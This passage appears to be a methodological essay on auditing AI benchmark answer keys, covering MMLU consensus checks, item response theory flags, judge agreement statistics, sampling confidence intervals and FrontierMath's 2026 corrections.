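When several models all give the same answer and it contradicts the answer key, the key may be wrong, though the models can also all be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes the clearest test of this so far, a December 2026 preprint by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Yue and Vance gave 5,406 of the questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and looked for cases where all twelve chose the same option and it differed from the key.

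There were 69 such cases. An earlier expert review called MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of them, and Yue and Vance resolved 29 more. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other the experts chose an answer that matched neither the key nor the models. Six cases remained unresolved. One of the 69 questions is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP does not change, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

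At least 91% of the alarms were therefore justified, but the method missed most of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among these questions. The models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. If the method catches the same 40% of all wrong keys, there are about 157 in total, given the 63 it found, or 3% of the questions. The true number is probably higher, since the errors that are easiest for reviewers to spot are also the easiest for models.

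One dissenting model is enough to hide an error in the answer key, and it may dissent because it saw the key during training, not because it reasoned badly. MMLU has been public for years, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, describes errors as simple as recording option C where the source had B. A model that reproduces such an error has most likely memorised it.

These wrong keys also inflate the measured overlap in models' mistakes. Kim and colleagues used MMLU questions, so two models that both correctly answered a question with a wrong key were counted as making the same error. The effect is largest for accurate models, which make few real mistakes. Wrong keys probably do not explain the whole pattern, but they are a reason to treat the 60% as an upper estimate.

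#### A statistical version

Requiring unanimity ignores how good each model is. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, take ability into account. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the version they use, the probability that a model matches the key is

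P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a measures how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The number c is the level for very weak models, which guess, and d is the level for very strong ones.

The probability that an ideal model matches the key, d, should be close to 1 if the key is correct. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flag the item if the second curve fits better. For example, they would flag an item that weak models get "right" 50% of the time and the strongest models 5% of the time, but would treat an item as merely hard if weak models get it right 5% of the time and strong ones 50%.

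They applied this to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. They set aside 1,822 items on which the models tied or nearly all gave the same answer, and flagged 874 of the rest. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those that weren't debatable had wrong answer keys.

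The 3% applies to more than 18,000 items, so it amounts to roughly 550 bad ones, and the flags caught only a little over half of the total. GPT-5.4 classified items as bad after weighing other models' arguments for and against each key. Land and Bikel read the top flagged items themselves and found GPT-5.4 accurate on many failures, though it sometimes defended a key when the question was a matter of taste. No expert checked the full set.

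Neither study is specific to mathematics. MMLU covers many subjects, and four of Land and Bikel's seven benchmarks involve judging which of several responses is better, so those answer keys are partly matters of opinion. The mathematics problems they included looked clean, as they flagged only 21 of 4,894 multiple-choice versions of MATH problems and 5 of 1,317 from GSM8K, both under 1%. Many people have already worked through those older problems, so new machine-generated ones could give quite different results.

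One MATH item on which models disagreed gives a matrix A with determinant −1 and asks for the determinant of 7A. Some models chose −49, assuming A is 2 × 2, and others chose −7ⁿ, which is correct for an n × n matrix when n is unspecified. Whether the answer key is correct depends on whether the question specifies the size of A, which counting votes cannot determine.

#### False alarms

The method can flag a correct key on hard questions. Land and Bikel found six such cases in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In these cases, weak models guessed and strong ones converged on a plausible wrong option. They conclude that a high score should send an item for review but should not change its key. The method would also have flagged the ArXivMath question, because nearly nine in ten attempts contradicted its correct key.

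In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models unanimously contradicted the answer key on 8.9% of questions about images. The paper treats these only as candidate errors in the key, because when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, describes a more modest check in which researchers took every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and compared it with the original exam. They found two wrong keys.

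A model can also investigate the alarms. In a medical benchmark, *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys of 612 questions without seeing the other models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, examined every objection, and 125 of the 136 objections stood. The audit included 60 questions that all twelve models had solved, and the auditor objected to none of them. This shows that the auditor does not object at random, but not that those 60 keys are right, because the auditor would probably share a mistake that all the models made.

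Land and Bikel's method also needs many models. Of the top 100 flagged questions, 98% had wrong answer keys when the method used all 114 models, but the figure fell to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven. MathArena's comparison of judges for its September 2026 BrokenArXiv edition covered eleven models, which is near the bottom of that range. A benchmark that is replaced every month may never collect enough responses for this kind of audit.

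### A judge matches a person

To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers usually have a person repeat some of its verdicts. Raw agreement is the share of verdicts that match. It can be misleading, as this invented case shows, in which a judge and a person each decide whether to accept 100 items:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 90 | 4 | 94 |
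| Judge rejects | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 items, which sounds excellent. But two reviewers who each rejected six items at random would agree almost as often. Both would accept an item with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 and both would reject it with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, so they would agree 88.72% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two have used:

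κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0328 / 0.1128, or about 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge and the person each rejected six items, but only two of these were the same. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the person on 94 items, two more than this one, but its κ would be 0.

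When nearly all items are good, raw agreement mostly measures how many are good. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) reports kappa alongside raw agreement for this reason. Pairs of its judges agree on 92.8% to 96.4% of answers in English, with kappas from 0.773 to 0.897. *ReviewMap* (2026), which uses models to classify comments in peer reviews, reports 90.0% agreement with people but a kappa of 0.633. Agreement in the low nineties can thus go with a kappa anywhere from 0.29 to nearly 0.8.

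Kappa has a weakness of its own, since it depends on how many bad items there are. Take a judge that rejects 90% of bad items and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, and compare it with a person who is always right:

| Items | Bad items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 94.9% | 0.40 |

The judge is the same in both rows. Raw agreement rises slightly and kappa falls by half, because 49 of the judge's 67 rejections in the second row are good items. The same problem affected the Lean-translation judges in the previous section as the translations improved. A benchmark's documentation would be more useful if it gave all four counts, so readers could see how many bad items the judge let through.

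The person checking a judge can also be wrong. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) is a small study of how models answer questions they can only partly answer. Its author checked a judge by hand in several rounds of 30 verdicts. Kappa was 0.89 in the first round but fell to 0.45 after the author added a category to the marking scheme, and five of the twelve disagreements were the author's own errors. A judge's agreement figure applies only to the instructions used when it was measured.

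#### Comparing answers

The easiest job for a judge is to decide whether a final answer equals the key. Fixed rules do this badly. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00". Until August 2026, MathArena used a parser built on SymPy, with a model judge as a backup. A person read the cases where the two disagreed, which were under 1% of answers. As the problems got harder, the parser needed increasing manual repair, and Dekoninck and colleagues replaced it with a judge. They ran the new judge on all earlier editions of ArXivMath, and it matched the known label on 99.65% of responses.

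*KCSAT-ML* (2026), another mathematics benchmark, reports a similar result on a larger scale. A GPT-5 judge and fixed rules agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 responses to questions with whole-number answers. In the 483 disagreements, the judge accepted a wrong answer 351 times and rejected a correct one 132 times. The rules could not extract an answer from a quarter of the responses, so the comparison leaves out the messiest ones, but errors this rare will hardly change a model's score.

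These figures show that the judge compares two expressions reliably. If the key is wrong, a perfect judge marks every correct response wrong.

#### Grading proofs

Grading proofs is harder. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Dekoninck and colleagues had three models grade each proof out of seven points against a detailed marking scheme. If the three grades were within two points of each other, the lowest counted. If not, the judges saw each other's reasoning, graded again, and the lowest new grade counted. The team had intended a limit of one point, but a bug in the pipeline widened it. Members of the team then reviewed every proof. This is how three of the models under test scored:

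| Proofs by | After human review | Three judges together | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

The panel's grades came within a point of the human grades, and so did GPT-5.4's alone. Gemini graded itself leniently, but it graded Claude even more leniently, so leniency explains its grades better than self-preference does. The human grades were not independent of the judges' grades, though, because the reviewers could read the judges' explanations. On two long geometry problems, the reviewers assumed that the three judges had together found every error, so any error that all three missed would also be missing from the human grades.

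### BrokenArXiv

BrokenArXiv avoids most of this difficulty by asking for proofs of statements that are false. A claimed proof must then be wrong, and the judge does not have to find the faulty step. It only has to determine what the response claims to have done:

| Points | What the response does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Claims to have proved the false statement |
| 1 | Quietly proves a different statement |
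| 2 | Admits that it changed the statement, or that it has no complete proof |
| 3 | Points out that the statement is false |

A response gets at most 1 point if its altered statement still contradicts the source paper. A model that always gives up would score 66.7%, and none of the open models scores higher.

In the first editions, a model made each false statement by altering a true one from an abstract. One of these concerns a puzzle on a network where every point has a light that starts on, and pressing a point switches its own light and those of its neighbours. The paper proves that pressing every point is the only way to turn all the lights off exactly when every point has an even number of neighbours and the network has an odd number of matchings. A matching is a set of links that share no endpoints. The altered version counts only perfect matchings, which include every point. A ring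 of four points refutes it. The ring has seven matchings (the empty one, four single links and two pairs of opposite links), so by the theorem, pressing all four points is the only solution. But only two of the matchings are perfect, and two is even, so the altered version wrongly implies that there is another solution.

Almost all the models found this counterexample by trying small cases. Since August 2026 the pipeline has instead used claims that a new paper refutes, such as a disproved conjecture. These claims are harder to dismiss because mathematicians had found them plausible. Before a person reviews an item, a model with the full paper has to derive the refutation independently.

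Dekoninck and colleagues tested the judge on 100 randomly chosen responses, and it agreed with a human annotator on 95. When they rechecked the five disagreements, three were the annotator's mistakes, which would leave the judge with two errors. The team describes rechecking only the disagreements, so this correction could only raise the judge's measured accuracy. Any response that both the judge and the annotator misread would still count as a success.

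The team also regraded the September responses with three stronger judges, which matched the original judge on 96.9% to 98.3% of verdicts. Ten of the eleven models' scores moved by 2.3 points or less. The eleventh, Muse Spark Open, gained between 5 and 7.5 points because some of its responses were too vague to classify. On LemmaBench, where judges decide whether a proof is correct, the choice of judge had moved GPT-5.5's score by 25 points. Asking a judge what a response claims is evidently much safer.

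A suspicious model could score well on BrokenArXiv by doubting everything. To test for this, the team gave GPT-6.1 Sol the corresponding true statements as well, with two attempts at each of 53 pairs:

| Response | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a full proof | 70 | 2 |
| Admits an incomplete proof | 34 | 49 |
| Rejects the statement | 2 | 55 |

The model clearly distinguishes between the two. The table does not show whether the 70 proofs are correct, and checking them would again require the hard kind of grading.

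### Mistakes that the checks share

Some agreement tests compare whole benchmarks instead of items. Dekoninck and colleagues had three models each write 65 questions from September's papers, with no human review. Four solvers ranked in the same order on all three sets, but their scores varied a good deal. Gemini 4 Argon solved 76% of GPT-6.1 Sol's questions and only 52% of its own. Gemini may write harder questions or more faulty ones, and the solvers' order does not show which. The order can stay the same even if a fair number of answer keys are wrong, as long as the errors lower every solver's score about equally.

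The most dangerous fault in an individual item is a misreading shared by the generator and the checker. Suppose a paper on necklaces mentions early on that it treats mirror images as the same, and a later theorem implies that there are 13 necklaces with six beads, each black or white. A pipeline asks how many such necklaces there are if rotations count as the same, and records 13 as the answer. Without the convention about mirror images, the answer is 14, because one pattern, black-black-white-black-white-white, can't be rotated into its reflection. A checker that reads the theorem confirms 13. The answer judge and a person grading with the same key both mark 14 as wrong, so their perfect agreement doesn't reveal the error.

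The solvers could expose this mistake because they see only the question, which is easy enough that they would all answer 14. On a research question that few models can solve, their answers would scatter, and a wrong key would look the same as a hard problem. Checking for consensus against the key is therefore least informative on the hardest items, which are also the ones where a pipeline is most likely to have misread its source.

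Solvers that see only the question can still make the same error as the source paper, as GPT-6.1 Sol did when it relied on the refuted 1996 theorem. Their answers then match the incorrect answer key, and only evidence from outside the paper, such as Nagy and Zhou's counterexample, can reveal the error.

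## What does expert review of a sample establish?

An expert who solves an item without looking at the source paper can expose a mistake that the generator, the judge and the paper all share. This is slow, so teams usually have experts review a sample and apply the result to the whole benchmark.

For EternalMath, Ma and colleagues drew 100 generated problems at random. Experts in the relevant fields derived each answer from the problem statement alone. They then checked whether the Python script preserved the conditions of the original theorem and compared the script's output with their own answer. By this test, 98 of the 100 problems were sound.

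The order of these steps is a strength because an expert who hasn't seen the key can't be swayed by it. On the necklace question in the previous section, such an expert would have found 14 and shown that the recorded answer, 13, was wrong. But the account of the audit doesn't give the number of experts, what was wrong with the two failures, or what happened when an expert couldn't solve a problem. The last omission matters because the hardest tier makes up 51.7% of the benchmark, and the best model solved only 7.7% of that tier. If the experts set aside the problems they couldn't solve, the 98% applies only to the easier ones.

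### Two errors in a hundred

Finding two errors in 100 items doesn't mean that the error rate is 2%. If 5% of all the items were bad, a random sample of 100 would still contain two or fewer bad ones about 12% of the time. A 95% confidence interval collects the error rates that the sample leaves plausible. Its upper end is the rate p at which a sample this clean would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

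(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ + 4,950p²(1 − p)⁹⁸ = 0.025

The three terms are the chances of finding no, one and two bad items, and 4,950 is the number of ways to pick two items out of 100. The solution, about 7.0%, is the upper end of the range. The lower end, about 0.2%, is the error rate at which two or more errors would turn up only 2.5% of the time. EternalMath's audit is therefore consistent with any error rate between about 0.2% and 7%.

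The simple formula in many textbooks, 2% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a range from −0.7% to 4.7%. An error rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low. Wilson's formula works better with small counts and gives 0.6% to 7.0%. *EgoIntent* (2026) uses it to audit a benchmark of short video steps.

An analysis of model failures on EternalMath covers 246 failures. If these are GPT-5.2's, which scored 49.4%, the test set had about 490 items, and anywhere from two to about 30 of them could be bad. That is tolerable while the best model scores near 50%, but not for a model near 95%, whose remaining failures could all be due to wrong answer keys. Reviewing more items narrows the range slowly. If the experts had checked 1,000 items and found 20 errors, the interval for the error rate would still run from 1.2% to 3.1%.

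### Samples with no errors

If the error rate is e, the chance that n random items are all sound is (1 − e)ⁿ. Suppose an auditor finds no errors and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below e. The sample must be large enough to push this chance down to 5%, which means

n ≥ log(1/0.05) / log(1/(1 − e))

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) uses this formula to plan checks of what an automatic filter has missed. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and log(1/(1 − e)) is close to e when e is small, so the upper limit is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If 100 sampled items contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%. With 300, it is probably below 1%.

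| Claim about the error rate | Clean items needed, 95% confidence | Clean items needed, 99% confidence | Clean items per set, to make the claim about ten sets at once with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 90 | 104 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 228 | 263 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 459 | 528 |

The last column applies to a team that wants to vouch for ten fields or ten monthly editions together. Each claim has its own chance of being wrong, so each must meet a stricter standard. All of the sample sizes assume that the reviewer finds no bad items. If the reviewer finds one, the required sample in the first row rises from 59 to 93.

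Small benchmarks gain little from sampling. The August 2026 edition of ArXivMath has 57 questions. To be 95% sure that at most two of them were bad, a reviewer would have to read 36 and find no errors, and reading the other 21 is not much extra work.

### Items that share a template

The formulas above treat every item as independent evidence, which is wrong for items made from the same template. Suppose reviewers pick 20 templates, read five items from each and find no errors. The rule of three for 100 clean items suggests an error rate below 3%. But if a misread theorem spoils every item that its template produces, the five items from each template amount to one check, and the exact upper limit for 20 clean checks is 13.9%.

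*EgoIntent* has the same problem with video. Its reviewers passed 724 of 756 samples, with a Wilson interval of 94.1% to 97.0%. The paper calls this interval descriptive because several samples can come from one video, and recommends an interval that treats each video as a unit. For a mathematics benchmark, the unit would be the template, or the source paper when one paper supplies several templates.

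Reading one item from each of 100 templates is much better than reading 100 items from a few templates, but it can miss a fault that appears only at certain values, such as n = 2 in a theorem about odd primes. Reviewers can look for such faults by trying the smallest and most unusual values that each template permits. Items chosen this way don't belong in the estimate of the error rate, because reviewers picked them deliberately.

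### What the reviewer does with each item

Two audits with the same sample size can differ greatly in depth. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, generated 1,854 multiple-choice questions from five textbooks on machine learning and finance. Their pipeline writes a chain of solution steps, then a question to fit it. A machine learning PhD and a doctoral student in finance each solved a sample of questions independently, compared their answers with the keys, and then read the supplied solutions. The reviewers spent 118 hours on 290 questions, or about 24 minutes each. At that pace, reviewing the whole set would take about 750 hours, while generating it cost $515.

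Checking a supplied solution, or comparing the question with its source, is quicker than solving the question independently. These checks catch slips and misquotations. But a reviewer who has just read the solution tends to adopt the interpretation of the question used there, and may not notice that the wording allows another.

Rating the clarity of a statement is lighter still, and it suits problems that nobody has solved. This is how the three kinds of review compare on common defects:

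| Defect | Solving from scratch | Checking a supplied solution or the source | Rating clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined symbol | Caught | Easy to miss, because the source supplies the meaning | Caught |
| Missing assumption | Usually caught, because the answer comes out different | Caught if the reviewer finds the place where the source states it | Caught only if the gap is visible in the wording |
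| Misread theorem | Caught | Usually caught | Missed |
| False theorem in the source | Caught if the solver doesn't rely on it | Usually missed | Missed |
| Guessable answer | Often caught | Sometimes caught | Missed |

Solving from scratch is the best of these methods, but the reviewer must be able to solve the problem. In research mathematics, this limits which items a given reviewer can check.

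### Reviewers who choose their own problems

The usual remedy is to let experts choose the problems they understand. *ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contains 14,056 problems collected from research papers and lists of open questions. It is intended for training models, and most of its problems have no known solution. Four doctoral students in mathematics each received about 1,000 problems in their field and were paid 26 dollars per review to assess the ones they felt familiar enough to judge.

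The reviewers rated whether a specialist could understand each statement without its source, but they did not rework the mathematics. Of 138 reviews, 115 gave the top mark for all five aspects: notation, terminology, assumptions, goal and references. Nineteen included notes, and Son and colleagues classified five of these (3.6% of all reviews) as reports of specific defects. One statement called a complex Lie group a compact real one. Another began with "or disprove" because the words before it were missing. A third used a strict condition where a weak one may have belonged, and the choice affects whether the problem is still open.

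The interval around 3.6%, from 1.2% to 8.3%, assumes that the students drew the problems at random. They chose the problems themselves, and the interval doesn't correct for any bias this introduced. Suppose that 700 problems in a pool are clearly written and 2% of them have defects, while the other 300 are unclear and 15% of them have defects. The pool's true defect rate is 5.9%. If reviewers avoid unclear problems, so that only one in ten of their choices is unclear, they will find a rate of about 3.3%. Adding more reviewers who choose in the same way would make the estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 5.9%.

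The choice can also have the opposite effect, because people notice more defects in a subject they know well. Son and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may favour familiar, tractable or interesting problems, and that they could not measure agreement between reviewers. The 3.6% mostly reflects one student's opinion of one area, since a specialist in number theory and arithmetic geometry wrote 99 of the 138 reviews. Number theory makes up only 5.7% of the collection, while mathematical physics makes up 14.4% and had no specialist.

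A better design would assign problems at random within each reviewer's field and record every problem the reviewer declines. The share declined would show how much of the benchmark the estimate does not cover. Reviewing all 14,056 problems at the same price would have cost about 365,000 dollars.

### Why hard items contain more errors

A random sample also stops being representative of the benchmark if the pipeline removes items after the review. Many pipelines keep only the items that strong models get wrong, which raises the share of bad items, as EternalMath's filter did in the earlier example.

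Take N items with error rate e, and a model that solves a share s of the sound items and never matches a wrong key. The model fails all eN bad items. It also fails (1 − e)(1 − s)N sound ones. The bad share among the items it fails is therefore

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

With e = 3% and s = 80%, this is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.2) = 0.03 / 0.224, or about 13%. If the model solves 95% of the sound items, the share rises to 38%.

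| Error rate before filtering | Model solves 50% of sound items | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 3% | 6% | 13% | 38% | 76% |
| 7% | 13% | 27% | 60% | 88% |

The columns also show what happens to a fixed benchmark as models improve. The number of bad items stays the same, but those items make up a growing share of the models' remaining failures.

The effect explains why Dekoninck and colleagues had to drop half of their last 24 contest problems. A problem qualified for that set, called Apex, only if four leading models of August 2025 each failed it on all four attempts. By the formula, if the models together solve 99% of the sound problems, a 1% error rate among the starting problems is enough to make half of the remaining ones flawed. A starting rate that low is plausible because the problems came from real competitions.

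The formula assumes that models never match a wrong key, but they sometimes do. If the model matched one wrong key in five, the 38% above would fall to 33%, so the effect would remain large. The items with matched wrong keys would be among those the model appears to solve, which reviewers are least likely to check.

EternalMath doesn't report how the two errors in its audit were distributed across difficulty tiers. A random sample of 100 items should include about 52 from the hardest tier. If both errors were in that tier, the interval for its error rate would be 0.5% to 13%, with an upper end almost twice that of the interval for the whole set.

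#### A test on two samples

Islam and colleagues reviewed two samples from each of their three sets. One was a random 10% or so of the questions. For the other, they drew questions at random from those that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had answered wrongly. Here the error rate means the share of wrong keys:

| Subject | Questions | Wrong keys, random sample | Wrong keys, questions a strong model missed |
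|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 970 | 3 of 100 (3%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |
| Corporate finance | 685 | 0 of 80 (0%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| Personal finance | 199 | 0 of 22 (0%) | 1 of 26 (3.8%) |
| Together | 1,854 | 3 of 202 (1.5%) | 2 of 88 (2.3%) |

The error rate was higher among the missed questions, as expected, but the counts are too small to measure the difference. One error in 15 questions (6.7%) is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. In machine learning, even the best model missed 28.3% of the questions, so the missed questions make up at least that share of the set. With a 3% error rate overall, no more than about 11% of the missed questions can have wrong answer keys, and the observed 6.7% is within that limit.

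In the personal finance row, the random sample of 22 questions contained no errors, but by the exact formula this rules out only error rates above about 13%. The other sample contained a wrong answer key, so the true rate is not zero.

Islam and colleagues say the error rates in their random samples are significantly lower than the 5% reported for GSM8K and the 6.5% for MMLU. The machine learning sample doesn't support this, because 3 errors in 100 questions give a confidence interval of 0.6% to 8.5%, which includes both figures. The claim is better supported for corporate finance, where finding no errors in 80 questions puts the rate below about 3.7%. But one student solved all of those questions, and the older figures are based on different definitions of an error.

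Reviewing missed questions can also bound the overall error rate with fewer reviews. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* makes the general point that an audit should focus on the items that could be wrong. Suppose that wrong keys occur only among missed questions, and that these make up 40% of the corporate finance set. The 47 clean reviews put the error rate among missed questions below 6.2%, so the rate for the whole set is below 40% of that, or 2.5%. This limit is tighter than the one from the 80 random reviews, but it may not hold if models' answers match some wrong keys. Reviewing a small random sample of the questions that the models solved would test that assumption.

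### Reading every item

The MathArena team reads every candidate question, so it doesn't estimate an error rate from a sample. The reviewers belong to the research group and have experience in solving problems and writing proofs. An interface shows them the paper, the generated question and the results of the automatic checks. Under the original procedure, they confirm that the pipeline applied its filters correctly and that the question is well defined, non-trivial and interesting. They drop the question when in doubt.

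If the one day of review per edition means eight working hours, the 57 questions of August 2026 got less than nine minutes each, and the reviewer also had to read the candidates that the team rejected. The textbook reviewers needed 24 minutes for multiple-choice questions. The MathArena reviewers must therefore be comparing most questions with their papers rather than deriving the results. Such a comparison should catch omitted conditions and misquoted formulas, but would probably miss a false theorem in the paper.

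The second review, after the models have answered, makes up for some of this. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the reviewer has a reason to work through that problem. Dekoninck and colleagues report that this review rarely changes anything. Rewriting a question at that stage could favour models that have already seen it, so the researchers remove a question only if they confirm a serious fault.

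The second look is in effect an audit of missed questions, and it takes less work as models improve. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5% on the August questions, so it missed about two of the 57. If those two had wrong keys, its true score would be 100%, and we would learn nothing from this edition about what the model cannot do. A 2% error rate was harmless on EternalMath, but here it would account for more than half of that model's failures.

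Reviewing every item removes sampling uncertainty but not reviewer error. FrontierMath needed corrections even though experts wrote it. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) audited a random sample from a benchmark of database queries and found 68 errors, 47 of which had survived an expert review programme. If reviewers miss a third of the bad items, an observed error rate of 2% means a true rate of 3%. The intervals in this section don't account for missed errors.

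### Audits that stop when they know enough

A team with thousands of items can't read them all and may not know in advance how many it needs to read. If it reviews items one at a time, recomputes an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each, and stops when the interval looks good, the 95% guarantee no longer holds. That guarantee applies only to a sample size fixed beforehand, and checking after every item gives the team many chances to stop when the interval is misleading.

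A sequential audit uses confidence intervals that stay valid however often the auditor checks the results. Suppose an auditor plays a betting game to show that the error rate is below 5%. The auditor starts with one unit of play money, multiplies it by 1.0263 after every sound item and halves it after every bad one. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.0263 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the auditor loses on average.

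Ville's inequality states that the chance of money in a fair game ever growing to 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20. An auditor whose money grows that much can therefore stop and claim an error rate below 5%, with at most a 5% risk of being wrong, whenever that happens. This takes 116 items if all are sound, and each bad item requires about 27 more sound ones. A fixed sample would need only 59 items if all were sound, but a single bad item would leave it unable to support the claim, while the sequential auditor can keep sampling.

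Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, play such a game against every possible error rate at once and keep the rates they have not yet refuted. Their main data are 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, grouped by recorded species and camera. To choose what to review next, they use a model to predict which groups are likely to contain errors, and they sample large, uncertain groups more often. Weights correct for the uneven sampling, so a poor prediction wastes reviews but doesn't bias the result.

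The new method needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. An earlier sequential method needed 4,021, a cautious formula for fixed samples needed 4,154, and the ordinary approximation needed 1,481. On two other datasets the approximation needed fewer reviews than the new method, but the comparison gave it the true variance, which an auditor wouldn't know.

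Lin and colleagues also show why an error rate can be the wrong thing to estimate. Labelling cattle as a lion adds a rare species to the record. The data gave a biodiversity score of 8.16 before experts corrected the labels and 4.94 afterwards. Similarly, in a mathematics benchmark, a wrong answer key does more harm to a comparison of the best models when it is on an item that only they can solve than when it is on an item that none of them can solve.

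Grouping helps even without a sequential method. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data with language models, separates labels by whether the models agreed. They agreed on 88.9% of the labels, and an audit estimated that 2.37% of these were wrong. Of the other 11.1%, 66.8% were wrong. The overall error rate was therefore 0.889 × 2.37% + 0.111 × 66.8% = 9.5%, and it fell to about 2.1% after an expert settled all the disagreements. The lower figure assumes that the expert was always right. No second person checked this, which *SynthAVE* lists as its main limitation.

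A mathematics pipeline could group its items by field, template, or how many models matched the answer key, and spend most of its expert hours on the items that no model solved. A sequential audit would suit a large templated set such as ASyMOB, which has 35,368 items. With an edition of 57 questions, the reviewer would check every question before the interval became narrow enough to stop.

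## What have full audits of mathematics benchmarks found?

If reviewers overlook most of the errors in a sample, reviewing a larger sample makes the estimated error rate more precise but still too low. FrontierMath is the clearest test of this so far. Specialists wrote its problems, and other specialists reviewed them and estimated how many errors remained. In 2026, Epoch AI went through the whole set again.

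### FrontierMath

Early estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were low. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an account of the corrected benchmark by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that early human reviews found about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%, which covers fatally ambiguous wording and faults in the answer key or in the script that checks submitted answers. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be safe.

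Epoch AI used the 10% error rate to estimate how many problems were beyond the models of the day. The main set, Tiers 1–3, had 290 private problems, and 127 runs of various models had together solved 165 of them (57%). Epoch AI guessed that further runs would raise this to 70% at most. Subtracting another 10% for errors left about 20% that seemed too hard. It also had GPT-5 try ten unsolved problems 100 more times each, and it solved none. Those failures could mean that the problems were very hard or that their answer keys were wrong.

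Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two repairs made in January 2026 to Tier 4, an extension of 50 research-level problems. One fixed a faulty grader, and regrading the old responses gave GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 an extra point each. The other corrected an error in a problem statement. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Epoch AI also corrected the wording of a public example problem after several models received no credit for correctly answering it as printed.

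The full review began with AI. In a notice dated 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June, with these changes:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
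| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". The final share of faulty problems is higher than the third that the AI review flagged in May, so either later work found more errors or the final count includes milder faults than the "fatal" ones of May. Epoch AI's announcements don't break the errors down by kind. Most of the faulty problems could be repaired, but more than a third of those in Tier 4 had to be removed, which suggests that research-level problems are also harder to fix.

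#### What the corrections did to the scores

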